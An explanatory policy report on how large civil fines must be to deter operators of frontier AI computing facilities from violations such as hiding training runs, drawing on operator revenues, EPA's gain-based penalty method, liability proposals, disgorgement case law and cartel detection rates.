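# How large civil fines must be to deter operators of frontier computing facilities

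## Civil penalties and the operators who would pay them

A civil penalty, or fine, is a sum of money that a public authority makes a violator pay without a criminal conviction. Regulators impose civil penalties in fields such as consumer finance, data protection and nuclear power. Proposals to license the largest AI computing facilities would add another. A frontier compute operator is a company that runs a facility large enough to train or serve the most capable AI models, whether for itself or for customers. Some of these companies take in more money in an hour than many laws let a regulator fine them for a violation. A fine that small barely affects their finances, and a company that treats fines as a business expense has no financial reason to obey.

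The statutory maximum, or cap, is the most the law allows for a violation, but the fine a regulator imposes can be far lower. European laws often set the cap as a percentage of turnover, a company's total annual revenue, so that the limit grows with the company.

### How a fine differs from other remedies

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Payments to harmed consumers* describes a civil money penalty as a fine the government can issue for certain violations of consumer protection law. It treats redress, the money a company pays back to the people it harmed, separately. The Parliament of Australia's *Guidance Note 2* distinguishes civil penalties from criminal law, describing them as monetary penalties that carry no possibility of imprisonment and do not create criminal offences.

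If a company trains a powerful model and conceals the run from a regulator entitled to know about it, the regulator can seek a civil penalty without a victim or a criminal conviction. It can also ask for more than the company's profit from the violation. A court can award damages only to someone who suffered a loss, so damages are unavailable if the run hurt nobody. Disgorgement would take only the profit, leaving the company roughly where it would have been had it complied, so the company would risk little by concealing the run. A criminal fine requires a prosecutor to win a conviction under the higher criminal standard of proof. An order to stop would end a run still in progress, but the company would keep whatever it had already learned or earned.

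An authority can use several of these remedies at once, and they sometimes overlap. The CFPB pays the penalties it collects into a relief fund for victims, so a fine can become compensation. In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court treated disgorgement to the Securities and Exchange Commission as a penalty for the purpose of applying a time limit on claims. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), it accepted disgorgement as an equitable remedy, provided the sum stayed within the wrongdoer's net profits and was for the victims. A regulator sizing a fine should count disgorgement separately, because taking $100 million of profit and adding a $20 million fine punishes the company by $20 million.

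### Who runs frontier compute

Very few companies run sites this large. Quartz (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, reported that five data centers of one gigawatt or more should come online in 2026, each run by a different hyperscaler (a company that builds the largest computing sites). One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant.

The biggest operators by revenue are cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity alongside many other businesses. Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $331.8 billion for the year to June 2026, including more than $100 billion from Azure, its cloud platform.

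Some AI developers run their own computing facilities. SpaceX, which now owns the Grok models and the Colossus data centers, took in $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Its AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of that, partly by leasing capacity to rival developers Anthropic and Google.

Specialist firms do little except build and rent out AI capacity. CoreWeave, the best known, forecasts 2026 revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

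It can be hard to say who operates a joint project such as Stargate, the data-center programme built around OpenAI. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* reports that OpenAI would receive the processing power, Oracle would supply hardware and software infrastructure, and SoftBank would secure the financing. Crusoe, a builder, and MGX, an Emirati investment fund, also take part. OpenAI's annualized revenue was almost $50 billion in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy.

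Anthropic is an example of a developer that depends on buildings owned by other companies. It had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's filing for a stock market listing. Yet it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. If a tenant like this hid a training run, a landlord that held the site licence might not know. A licensing law would have to settle whether the landlord, the tenant or both are liable for the breach.

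| Company | Kind of operator | Latest revenue figure | Revenue per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud company | $331.8 billion, year to June 2026 | $909 million | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | AI developer, mostly renting | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $185 million | Rijo |
| SpaceX | AI developer with its own sites | $14.6 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $159 million | Gerut |
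| OpenAI | AI developer in a joint project | Almost $50 billion, annualized, September 2026 | Almost $137 million | IntuitionLabs |
| CoreWeave | Specialist data-center firm | $13.0–13.3 billion, forecast for 2026 | About $36 million | Wheatley |

The daily figures come from simple division. They show that a fixed fine would affect operators unequally, since $10 million equals about 16 minutes of Microsoft's revenue but between six and seven hours of CoreWeave's.

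But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can afford. Microsoft made $133.7 billion of net income in the same year, so a fine of 1% of its revenue would cost it about nine days' profit. CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter alone, and a fine of 1% of its revenue would add roughly $130 million to its losses. Borrowing is already very expensive for CoreWeave, and Wheatley notes that some of its bonds recently yielded more than 16%. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

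### What a gigawatt costs and earns

A fine can be based on the company's revenue or on the money that flows through the licensed site. The second measure is closer to what a violation at the site might be worth.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical US site with one gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. This covers electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes, plus the purchase price of the buildings and servers spread over their working lives. The annual cost depends heavily on how long the computing equipment lasts, rising to about $13 billion if it lasts three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. In separate work, Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

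Actual contracts are the best evidence of what operators earn. IREN (2025), a specialist operator, announced a five-year deal worth about $9.7 billion to supply Microsoft from data centers with 200 megawatts of computing load. That is about $1.94 billion a year, or $9.7 billion a year per gigawatt. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years for roughly 4.5 gigawatts, according to IntuitionLabs, which is about $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt.

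Short contracts pay much more per gigawatt than long ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter, compared prices across the operators' disclosures and found that five-year contracts paid $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion per gigawatt a year, while CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months paid about $40 billion. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also used the $40 billion figure in an October 2026 talk. The comparison is rough because the contracts differ in date, chip type and the buyer's credit.

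The per-megawatt figures also differ in which power they are based on. Some use only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while others use the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that IREN's $9.7 million per megawatt of computing load is equivalent to about $6.1 million per megawatt of total facility power. A law that tied fines to a site's capacity would need to specify which measure applied, or operators would choose the one that suited them.

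### What a compute licence could punish

Licensing for frontier compute is still only a proposal. A licence would set conditions on what the operator trains at the facility, and a regulator could inspect operators and punish them. Related laws and bills cover parts of this. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A US Senate package of July 2026 would create what King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

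Compute Forecast's opinion piece *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard* presents the country's approach to licensing AI data centers as a template for compute permits elsewhere, so it would be too strong to claim that no country licenses such sites in any form. But a permit for a data center may not cover the training runs inside it, and one commentator's description does not establish that Singapore's permits do.

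The available models for fines come from the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the EU AI Act and US nuclear regulation. None was written for compute licences, so each needs adapting.

A compute licence could attach fines to at least six breaches:

- Not registering. The company runs a site above the licensing threshold without applying, or expands a licensed site and keeps the new capacity off the books.
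- Hiding a training run that the licence obliges the operator to declare.
- Making false reports, for instance by understating the number of chips or the amount of computation, or by leaving out a serious incident.
- Refusing inspectors, either at the gate or by withholding the logs they need.
- Weak security, above all around model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.
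- Defying a suspension order, by carrying on after the regulator has told the operator to halt.

Several of these violations have counterparts in ordinary infrastructure law. A UK bill introduced in November 2025 would require designated data centers to notify the regulator, secure their systems, report incidents and answer requests for information, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Hiding a training run is the new violation, because infrastructure regulators do not normally ask what a customer's computers are calculating.

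Breaches also tend to come in groups. An operator that hides a run will probably have to falsify a report to keep it hidden, and may then have a reason to keep inspectors away from the logs. The law has to specify whether this counts as one violation or three, which can triple the maximum fine. Operators also gain from different breaches in different ways. Weak security saves them the cost of guards, engineers and slower work, while defying a suspension order lets them keep earning revenue each day they defy it.

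### The reference operator and the undeclared run

To make the arithmetic easier to follow, the examples use the same invented company and violation throughout. The reference operator has group revenue of $100 billion a year, or $274 million a day. Of that, $10 billion a year, or $27.4 million a day, comes from a single licensed site with one gigawatt of computing load.

The group is large but plausible. Its revenue is a little under a third of Microsoft's and more than seven times CoreWeave's forecast. It is also higher than the AI developers' revenue. At their latest quarterly rates, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year and SpaceX about $58 billion, though both are growing quickly enough that they may close the gap.

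The reference site's revenue of $10 billion a year is close to the IREN contract's $9.7 billion per gigawatt and towards the bottom of the range for five-year deals. It exceeds Epoch AI's central cost estimate of $8.5 billion by about $1.5 billion a year, but that margin would become a loss if the hardware wore out in three years. At short-contract prices, the same site would take in about four times as much. The example is therefore cautious, and a fine that looks adequate for the reference site could be too small for a site that sells its capacity by the month.

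In the violation considered here, the reference operator conducts an undeclared training run for 60 days, hides it from the regulator, and gains $600 million. That figure is an assumption and does not come from a real case. It equals a little over two days of the group's revenue, or 0.6% of its annual revenue. For the site, it equals about 22 days of revenue, or 40% of a year's margin on the central cost estimate. Group executives might barely notice the gain, while the site's managers could see it as the difference between an ordinary year and an excellent one. A $10 million fine would recover one sixtieth of the gain.

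The first step in sizing a fine is to estimate the operator's gain from the violation in costs saved, costs delayed and revenue won. The second is to estimate the detection probability, the chance that the violation is discovered and fined. The legislature then sets a statutory maximum high enough to allow the fine these estimates require, and the regulator grades violations by severity, charges for the days a breach continues, and collects the money. The final step is to check whether the expected penalty, the fine multiplied by the detection probability, exceeds the gain.

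## What the operator gains and what others stand to lose

Assume for now that the regulator discovers every violation and always collects the fine. The necessary size of the fine then depends on whether it has to outweigh the harm the violation does to other people or the operator's gain from it.

A fine equal to the harm works like a price. If hiding a training run earned an operator $600 million and cost everyone else $100 million, the operator would hide the run, pay the $100 million and keep the rest. Economists who favour this kind of fine would accept that outcome, because the operator's gain exceeds the harm to others. If the harm were $2 billion, the same operator would obey. The regulator only has to measure the harm, because the operator knows its own gain and can compare the two.

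A fine larger than the operator's gain is meant to stop the violation altogether, because it leaves the operator worse off than complying would have, however small the harm. But it also deters the occasional violation that would have done more good than harm, as can happen when a rule is badly written.

### Errors in measuring harm and gain

A regulator with perfect information could stop every violation whose harm exceeds its gain by setting the fine equal to either the harm or the gain. Real regulators make mistakes, and these weaken gain-based fines much more than harm-based ones. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the example of an act that earns someone $1,000. If a court estimates the gain at $950 and takes that amount, the person keeps $50 and has a reason to commit the act whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A court that charged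 for the harm could value a $200,000 harm at half the true figure and still prevent the act, because the charge would be a hundred times the gain.

A numerical example compares fines based on gain with fines based on harm in an imaginary population of one million people. Each person's gain from a harmful act is between $1 and $100, as is the harm, and the two are unrelated. Welfare is the total gain minus the total harm from the acts people choose to commit, and with perfect measurement it is $16.665 million. If the court misjudges both gain and harm by up to $1, and people know in advance which way it will err, welfare falls by 32% under gain-based fines and by less than 1% under harm-based fines. If the largest possible error on harm rises to $25 while the limit for gain stays at $1, welfare falls by 35% under gain-based fines and by 4% under harm-based fines.

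A gain-based fine makes breaking the rule worth exactly as much as obeying it, so even a slight underestimate of the gain makes the violation profitable. Polinsky and Shavell suggest charging the gain "plus an additional amount" large enough to deter even if the estimate is low. They think this might work better than a harm-based fine, because smaller fines tend to cost less to impose. They also cite a US racketeering statute that lets courts fine a defendant up to twice the gross profits of an offence.

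In their analysis, when violators can anticipate the errors, harm-based fines are sure to do better than gain-based fines only if the largest error in estimating harm is small enough. This condition matters for AI because the uncertainty about a disaster that has never happened is much larger than an error of $25 on a scale of $100.

### How the EPA calculates a violator's gain

Under a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy dating from 1984, a civil penalty should recover at least what the violator gained by breaking the rules. The policy adds a second sum, called the gravity component, to reflect the seriousness of the violation. EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) explains the policy on recovering gains in detail.

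One commenter asked EPA to set the penalty at the violator's gain or the environmental damage, whichever was less. EPA called this "entirely unacceptable" because a company that expected to gain more than the damage it caused would have an incentive to break the law, and firms that had paid to comply would lose out. EPA also considered environmental damage extremely hard to express in dollars, and thought it should weigh social costs when writing the rule.

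EPA's position conflicts with Polinsky and Shavell's only when the harm is smaller than the operator's gain. When the harm is larger, a fine equal to the harm also removes the operator's gain. A legislature could satisfy both positions by setting the fine at the harm or the gain, whichever is greater, if it could measure them.

EPA usually measures the gain with a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit". BEN compares what the company spent with what it would have spent if it had complied on time.

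1. Delayed costs are those the company paid late, such as the price of equipment it should have installed earlier. The company gains the return it could earn on the money in the meantime.
2. Avoided costs are those it never paid, typically labour, energy and maintenance during the violation. The company gains the whole amount, plus the return on it.
3. Present value puts sums from different years on the same footing. BEN discounts both sets of costs back to the first day of the violation and subtracts one from the other. It then adds interest up to the day the company pays the penalty.
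4. EPA adds the gravity component, which leaves the violator worse off than companies that obeyed.

As a formula:

Penalty = (present value of complying on time − present value of complying late) × (1 + r)^t + gravity

Here r is the yearly rate of return and t is the number of years from the start of the violation to the payment.

Suppose a compute licence requires a security system that costs $50 million to install and $10 million a year to run. The operator installs it two years late and pays the penalty a year after that. The operator earns 10% a year on its money and would have paid each year's running costs at the end of the year.

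| Cost, valued at the start of the violation | Complying on time | Complying two years late |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | $50.0 million | $41.3 million |
| Running costs for the first two years | $17.4 million | None |
| Total | $67.4 million | $41.3 million |

The difference is $26.0 million. Three years of interest at 10% raise it to $34.65 million. Two thirds of that comes from the running costs and one third from the late installation. A regulator that charged only the $20 million of unpaid running costs would leave the operator $14.65 million ahead. Adding a gravity component of, say, $15 million would bring the penalty to $49.65 million.

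This example leaves out inflation and tax, both of which BEN includes. Accounting for tax would lower the result, because spending on compliance reduces a company's tax bill. Fines are rarely deductible, so the company bears their full cost.

BEN's main attraction is that it needs little information. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* lists its inputs as the dates of violation, compliance and payment, the cost of complying, and the year of that estimate. EPA designed BEN for settlement talks. Because nobody can cross-examine a computer model, the agency relies on a financial expert instead if a case goes to trial.

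A compute regulator could apply the same method to weak security, which mostly saves the operator money. Hiding a training run is different, because the operator does it to bring in more money.

### What the undeclared run is worth

BEN assumes that a violation doesn't change the company's revenue. When a violation increases revenue, EPA calls the extra benefit an "illegal competitive advantage". EPA gives the example of selling the banned pesticide DDT on the black market. NEWMOA, an association of state environmental agencies in the US Northeast, calls such gains "wrongful profits" in its training notes and says that BEN leaves them out (NEWMOA, 2022).

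The gain is still, as EPA defines it, the difference in present value between what happened and what would have happened if the company had obeyed. Suppose the operator left the run undeclared to avoid a 60-day review, and its new model went on sale 60 days early as a result. If each day of that lead is worth $10 million in profit, the gain is $600 million.

A lead worth $10 million a day is plausible for a company of this size. It equals about 3.6% of the reference operator's daily revenue of $274 million, and about 7% of OpenAI's, which is almost $137 million. These percentages slightly understate the extra sales needed, because the $10 million is profit and the sales would also have to cover the cost of serving new customers.

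The result depends entirely on two guesses, the value of a day and the number of days.

| Value of the lead per day | 30 days early | 60 days early | 90 days early |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $150 million | $300 million | $450 million |
| $10 million | $300 million | $600 million | $900 million |
| $20 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |

Halving the daily value lowers the 60-day figure to $300 million, and doubling it raises the figure to $1.2 billion. A regulator might struggle to show which is right. Some customers who sign up during the lead would have come two months later anyway, so the operator only receives their payments sooner. Others would have chosen a rival and may now stay for years, so the gain could continue long after the 60 days. A competitor might launch a better model in the second week and wipe out most of the advantage. The operator also learns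 from its early users and will use some of that knowledge in its next model.

EPA asked for comments on whether it could build a model for such cases, and commenters broadly agreed that it could not. It has declined to set a formula and examines each case on its facts. A compute regulator would have to do the same, and its best evidence would probably be the operator's sales forecasts and the record of earlier launches.

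The operator's gain depends even more on what the regulator would have decided about the run than on the value of a day. If the regulator would have approved the run after 60 days, the operator gains only the lead. The cost of the computing doesn't count, because the operator would have paid it either way. If the regulator would have refused, there would have been no legal model to sell, as with the DDT, so the gain is everything the model earns minus what it cost to train and run. That could be many times $600 million.

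The fine needed also depends on when it is paid. If the operator can earn 10% a year on its money and pays the fine two years after making the $600 million gain, the gain will have grown to $726 million. A $600 million fine would then leave the operator $126 million ahead.

A fine of exactly $600 million is therefore a poor choice even if detection is certain. If the true value of the lead were $20 million a day, the operator would keep half its gain. A fine of $1.2 billion, twice the central estimate, would remove the gain across the whole range from $5 million to just under $20 million a day. Polinsky and Shavell recommend this extra margin, and EPA's gravity component could supply it.

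### Pricing a rare catastrophe

A hidden run may well hurt nobody, so a harm-based fine must be based on the harm it could have caused. The usual method is to multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose the worst outcome of the run would cost the world $1 trillion. Hiding the run adds $10 million in expected harm if it raises the chance of that outcome by 1 in 100,000, and $1 billion if it raises the chance by 1 in 1,000.

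The operator would earn back a $10 million fine in one day of its lead. A $1 billion fine would exceed its gain by $400 million, so it would declare the run. A fine based on expected harm would equal the operator's $600 million gain if the probability of catastrophe were about 1 in 1,667. At any lower probability, the fine would be too small to deter the violation. There is no record of past catastrophes to show whether the true probability is higher or lower than that.

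The calculation should also count only the risk that the violation adds, because a declared run carries some danger too. If a hidden run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, and a review would have halved that chance, hiding the run would add a risk of 1 in 2,000. The expected harm from hiding it would be $500 million, and an operator that paid for that harm would still come out $100 million ahead.

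The usual advice to base fines on harm rather than gain therefore looks weak for the undeclared run. The estimate of harm varies by a factor of 100, while the estimate of gain varies by a factor of four. Fining an operator for the risk of a run it hid is also somewhat circular, because the regulator needs to know about the run to estimate the risk. It is safer to start with a fine based on the gain, with a generous margin, and raise it for harm when there is evidence of serious danger.

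### Weil's proposal to charge for the risk early

A legal system could also charge violators only after harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell show why a charge based on gain fails in that case. Suppose an act earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. If the violator gives up the $100 only when the harm occurs, the expected charge is $50 and the act is still profitable. Charging for the full harm raises the expected charge to $250, which is enough to deter the act. But this works only if the violator can pay, and no company could pay $1 trillion.

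The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI falls in this gap, because it lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Private insurance has a similar limit. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far, but that expectation does not extend to catastrophic risks.

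Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a much larger one, the court would add a sum for the catastrophic risk the developer had taken. In a simplified case, a developer's conduct creates $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm and also a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident. A court would have to add $10 billion to the award for the smaller accident to make the developer's expected payment for the catastrophic risk equal the full $1 billion.

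In an online comment, Weil says the extra damages would be available only if the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. Without that condition, a company could have to pay for a danger unrelated to the accident before the court.

The independent researcher Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections:

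- Courts have never used punitive damages in this way. Doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would require a major change across the whole of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.
- It may be hard to find smaller accidents that really do go along with the catastrophic risks.
- Judges and juries would have to estimate how closely the two are connected. Their answers would probably vary widely and miss much of the available information.
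- The signal to developers would be faint, and some might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work.

Weil has also acknowledged that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the large ones. Weil answers that the formula should depend heavily on how much the catastrophic risk falls when the smaller harm does. That seems right in principle, but it further complicates an estimate that Trout already doubts courts can make. On the Institute for Law & AI's blog, Weil also concedes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce smaller accidents as a warning.

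Others disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main policy problem of frontier AI. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose combining the punitive damages with strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

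Trout proposes that every developer above a set level of computing pay the government a fee before each training run, priced according to the run's risk. In return, the government would cover certain disasters. An agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts would provide the probabilities. Respondents would be paid more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. This technique, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, is meant to make honesty the most profitable strategy. Developers would take the survey too, but the agency could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

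The US government used to charge nuclear plants for similar cover by multiplying their maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout observes that this gave operators no reason to be more careful once they had chosen the size of the plant. A flat fee per gigawatt of computing would have the same defect. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout still draws on the nuclear model for a scheme in which developers alone would be liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance.

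A legislature could avoid much of the first objection to Weil's plan by writing a charge for risk into a licensing law, since courts would not have to stretch punitive damages to a new purpose. The risk would still be hard to estimate. But a fee for each run would make fines easier to calculate, because an operator that hid a run would also escape the fee, and EPA's method would count the unpaid fee as an avoided cost.

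### Disgorgement after *Sripetch*

Disgorgement is also based on the operator's gain, but it adds nothing to that amount. If a court underestimated the reference operator's $600 million gain, the operator would still profit from the violation, so disgorgement must be combined with a fine.

The US Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) settled whether courts can order defendants to give up their profits without evidence that investors lost money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Ongkaruck Sripetch of running fraudulent schemes with the shares of at least 20 small companies. In some schemes, Sripetch and others bought shares, promoted them and sold them once the price rose. The SEC sought more than $4.1 million in disgorgement, and Sripetch objected that it had no evidence of such losses.

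On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the SEC did not have to show that victims lost money to obtain disgorgement. The Court explained that damages depend on what the victim lost, while disgorgement depends on what the wrongdoer gained. It cited older cases in which the owner of a right had lost little or nothing. In one, a man charged tourists to visit a cave, about a third of which lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and lost nothing, but a court still awarded him a third of the profits. The Court said that courts applying equity, the body of law behind disgorgement, traditionally prefer to take a wrongdoer's profit rather than let the wrongdoer keep it, even when the victim is no poorer.

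A hidden training run can be very profitable and hurt nobody, but that reasoning may not cover it. The neighbour had a right to the part of the cave under his land, and Sripetch had accepted that the schemes violated investors' legally protected interests. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues note in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* that the ruling leaves open whether the SEC can take profits from a technical violation that invades no such interest. Failing to declare a training run is a violation of this kind, and the defence lawyer Ashwin Ram, writing in Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* (2026), picks out failures to register or report as the best cases in which to fight the agency.

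The SEC conceded that it could take only net profits that the violation caused. The reference operator would argue that its model was going on sale anyway, so the violation earned it only the 60-day lead. It would then argue for the lowest value per day that the evidence allowed.

The law is also unsettled on who should receive the money. The Court assumed, without deciding, that disgorged profits must still go to victims. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that disgorgement under the SEC's current statute requires a jury trial. He pointed out that in 2024 the SEC obtained orders for $6.1 billion and returned only $345 million to victims. To him, this made the practice look like a system of fines. A compute regulator with no victims to repay would be even more open to that criticism.

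*Sripetch* concerns the SEC's statute, so the power it describes would not extend to a new regulator. A US licensing law could avoid several of these disputes by authorising a civil penalty based on the operator's gain, payable to the government whether or not anyone suffered a loss. But operators would then be entitled to the procedural protections that come with a penalty. The Court noted that it had held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks a civil penalty.

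## Allowing for the chance of being caught

A regulator will miss some violations, and operators know it. If a hidden training run has a one-in-four chance of ending in a fine, a fine equal to the $600 million gain costs the operator only $150 million on average, leaving an average gain of $450 million. The fine has to be larger to make up for the three times in four when the operator pays nothing.

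The economist Gary Becker worked out how much larger in an essay of 1968, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from the other uses of their time and money. For a company that cares only about its average profit, this becomes a short formula. Let G be the gain, F the fine and p the detection probability. The violation earns G − pF on average, so it stops paying when

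pF > G, or equivalently F > G / p

The fraction 1/p is the multiplier, the number of times the gain that the fine must exceed.

| Detection probability | Multiplier | Fine needed for the undeclared run | Share of the reference operator's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $600 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2 | $1.2 billion | 1.2% |
| 25% | 4 | $2.4 billion | 2.4% |
| 15% | 6.7 | $4 billion | 4% |
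| 5% | 20 | $12 billion | 12% |
| 1% | 100 | $60 billion | 60% |

At exactly these sums the operator breaks even, so the fine has to be a little higher. The multiplier also enlarges any error in the estimated gain. If the 60-day lead was really worth $1.2 billion, the operator would need to face $4.8 billion at a 25% chance of being caught and $8 billion at 15%.

A violation counts as detected here only if an inspector notices something odd, the regulator proves the violation, and the fine survives an appeal. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the detection probability is about 22%. Any disgorgement counts towards the total penalty, because the operator pays it only when caught. At a detection probability of 25%, an operator that would also have to surrender its $600 million profit needs to face a fine of $1.8 billion.

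### Becker's case for high fines and few inspections

Inspectors, investigators and courts cost money, but a fine costs society very little because it mostly moves money from the company to the public. Becker saw that if offenders respond only to the product of the detection probability p and the fine F, a government can halve p, double F and have the same number of offences for less money. Repeating this step would lead to the cheapest policy, which is almost no enforcement and an enormous fine for the few offenders caught.

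For the undeclared run, the expected penalty is $600 million whether the fine is $2.4 billion with a 25% chance of being caught, $24 billion with a 2.5% chance, or $240 billion with a 0.25% chance. The $240 billion fine is more than two years of the reference operator's revenue.

The argument depends on how offenders feel about risk. In Becker's model, an offender who dislikes risk responds more to a higher fine, and one who enjoys risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker quotes Lord Shawness's view that "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." If that is right, the model implies that offenders like risk, and early studies of seven US felonies pointed the same way. A large company's attitude to risk is hard to judge. Shareholders with money in hundreds of firms may not mind the risk of one fine, while a site manager whose bonus depends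 on this year's results might take a risk that the shareholders would refuse.

### Why enormous fines stop working

A company cannot pay more than it has, so *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), which mathematically models institutions that audit applicants for false information, caps the penalty. The owners of a company worth $3 billion have little reason to fear a $40 billion fine more than a $4 billion one, since either would wipe out their investment. Dividing the gain from a violation by the largest possible fine gives the break-even detection probability, below which no fine can deter the violation. For the undeclared run, this probability would be 3% if the reference operator could pay at most $20 billion. It would be 30% for a smaller firm that stood to gain the same amount but could pay only $2 billion.

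Regulators also fine innocent companies by mistake. This harms those companies and weakens deterrence, because an operator that might be fined anyway gains less by complying. Let q be the chance that a compliant operator is fined. A violation is unprofitable only when (p − q)F > G. With p at 25% and q at 5%, the fine needed to deter the undeclared run rises from $2.4 billion to $3 billion, and a compliant operator loses $150 million on average. If the regulator inspected twice as much and both chances doubled, to 50% and 10%, a fine of $1.5 billion would be enough. A compliant operator would still lose $150 million on average, but each mistaken fine would cost half as much.

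Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion. Applicants in their model respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a higher penalty can offset less detection without changing their behaviour. But a planner who counts the harm of false accusations prefers more detection and milder penalties, while an institution that does not bear that harm prefers less detection and harsher penalties. The model concerns people applying for loans or college places, so only its logic carries over to compute. That logic still gives reason to worry about a regulator that keeps the fines it collects and is never held accountable for its mistakes.

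Larger fines also encourage companies to spend more on concealment. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added this spending to the standard model and found that the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible one. Suppose the reference operator could spend $100 million to reduce its detection probability from 25% to 15%. Under a $2.4 billion fine, its expected penalty would fall from $600 million to $360 million, and it would make $140 million from the violation after paying for the concealment. The fine would have to exceed about $3.3 billion to deter it. That is less than the $4 billion in the table because the operator must also pay for the concealment. But under a $10 billion fine, an operator that still meant to break the rule could justify spending up to $1 billion to reduce its detection probability by the same ten percentage points, and that spending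 would benefit nobody else.

Boyer, Faye and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guiding Principles in Setting Cartel Sanctions* that fines based on Becker's reasoning will often violate the legal principle of proportionality, under which a sanction should match the harm done. A company fined four times its gain is in effect paying for three undiscovered violations, which a court may not accept.

### What cartel cases reveal about detection

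Nobody has a record of hidden training runs from which to calculate a detection rate. The best-studied comparison is with cartels, groups of companies that agree to fix prices or divide up markets. Like hidden training runs, cartels are run by businesses in secret and for profit.

The standard method comes from *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991), which estimated the chance of detection from the lifespans of cartels that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted. Shorter lifespans imply faster detection. The model assumes that cartels form at random, that each has the same chance of ending in any year, whatever its age, and that a cartel ends because the authorities discover it. The annual chance of detection is then one divided by the average lifespan, so an average of six years implies about 17%. Bryant and Eckard put the chance of indictment at no more than 13% to 17% a year.

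Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008, *Cartels*) repeated the estimate for Europe and found almost the same rate. Later studies applied the method to Spain (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019, *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*) and Peru (Galano and García Oré, 2026, *Probability of Cartel Detection*).

| Study | Cartels studied | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | 184 US convictions, 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
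| Combe and colleagues | 86 European Commission convictions, 1969–2007 | 12.9–13.3% |
| García-Verdugo and colleagues | Cartels detected in Spain, 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| Galano and García Oré | Cartels sanctioned in Peru since 1992 | 18–31% |

Other methods give similar numbers. García-Verdugo and colleagues describe one that the economist Peter Ormosi borrowed from ecology. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many turn up in the next catch. Ormosi treated companies that the European Commission had caught as the marked animals, and estimated that the detection rate was mostly between 10% and 20% a year from 1985 to 2009.

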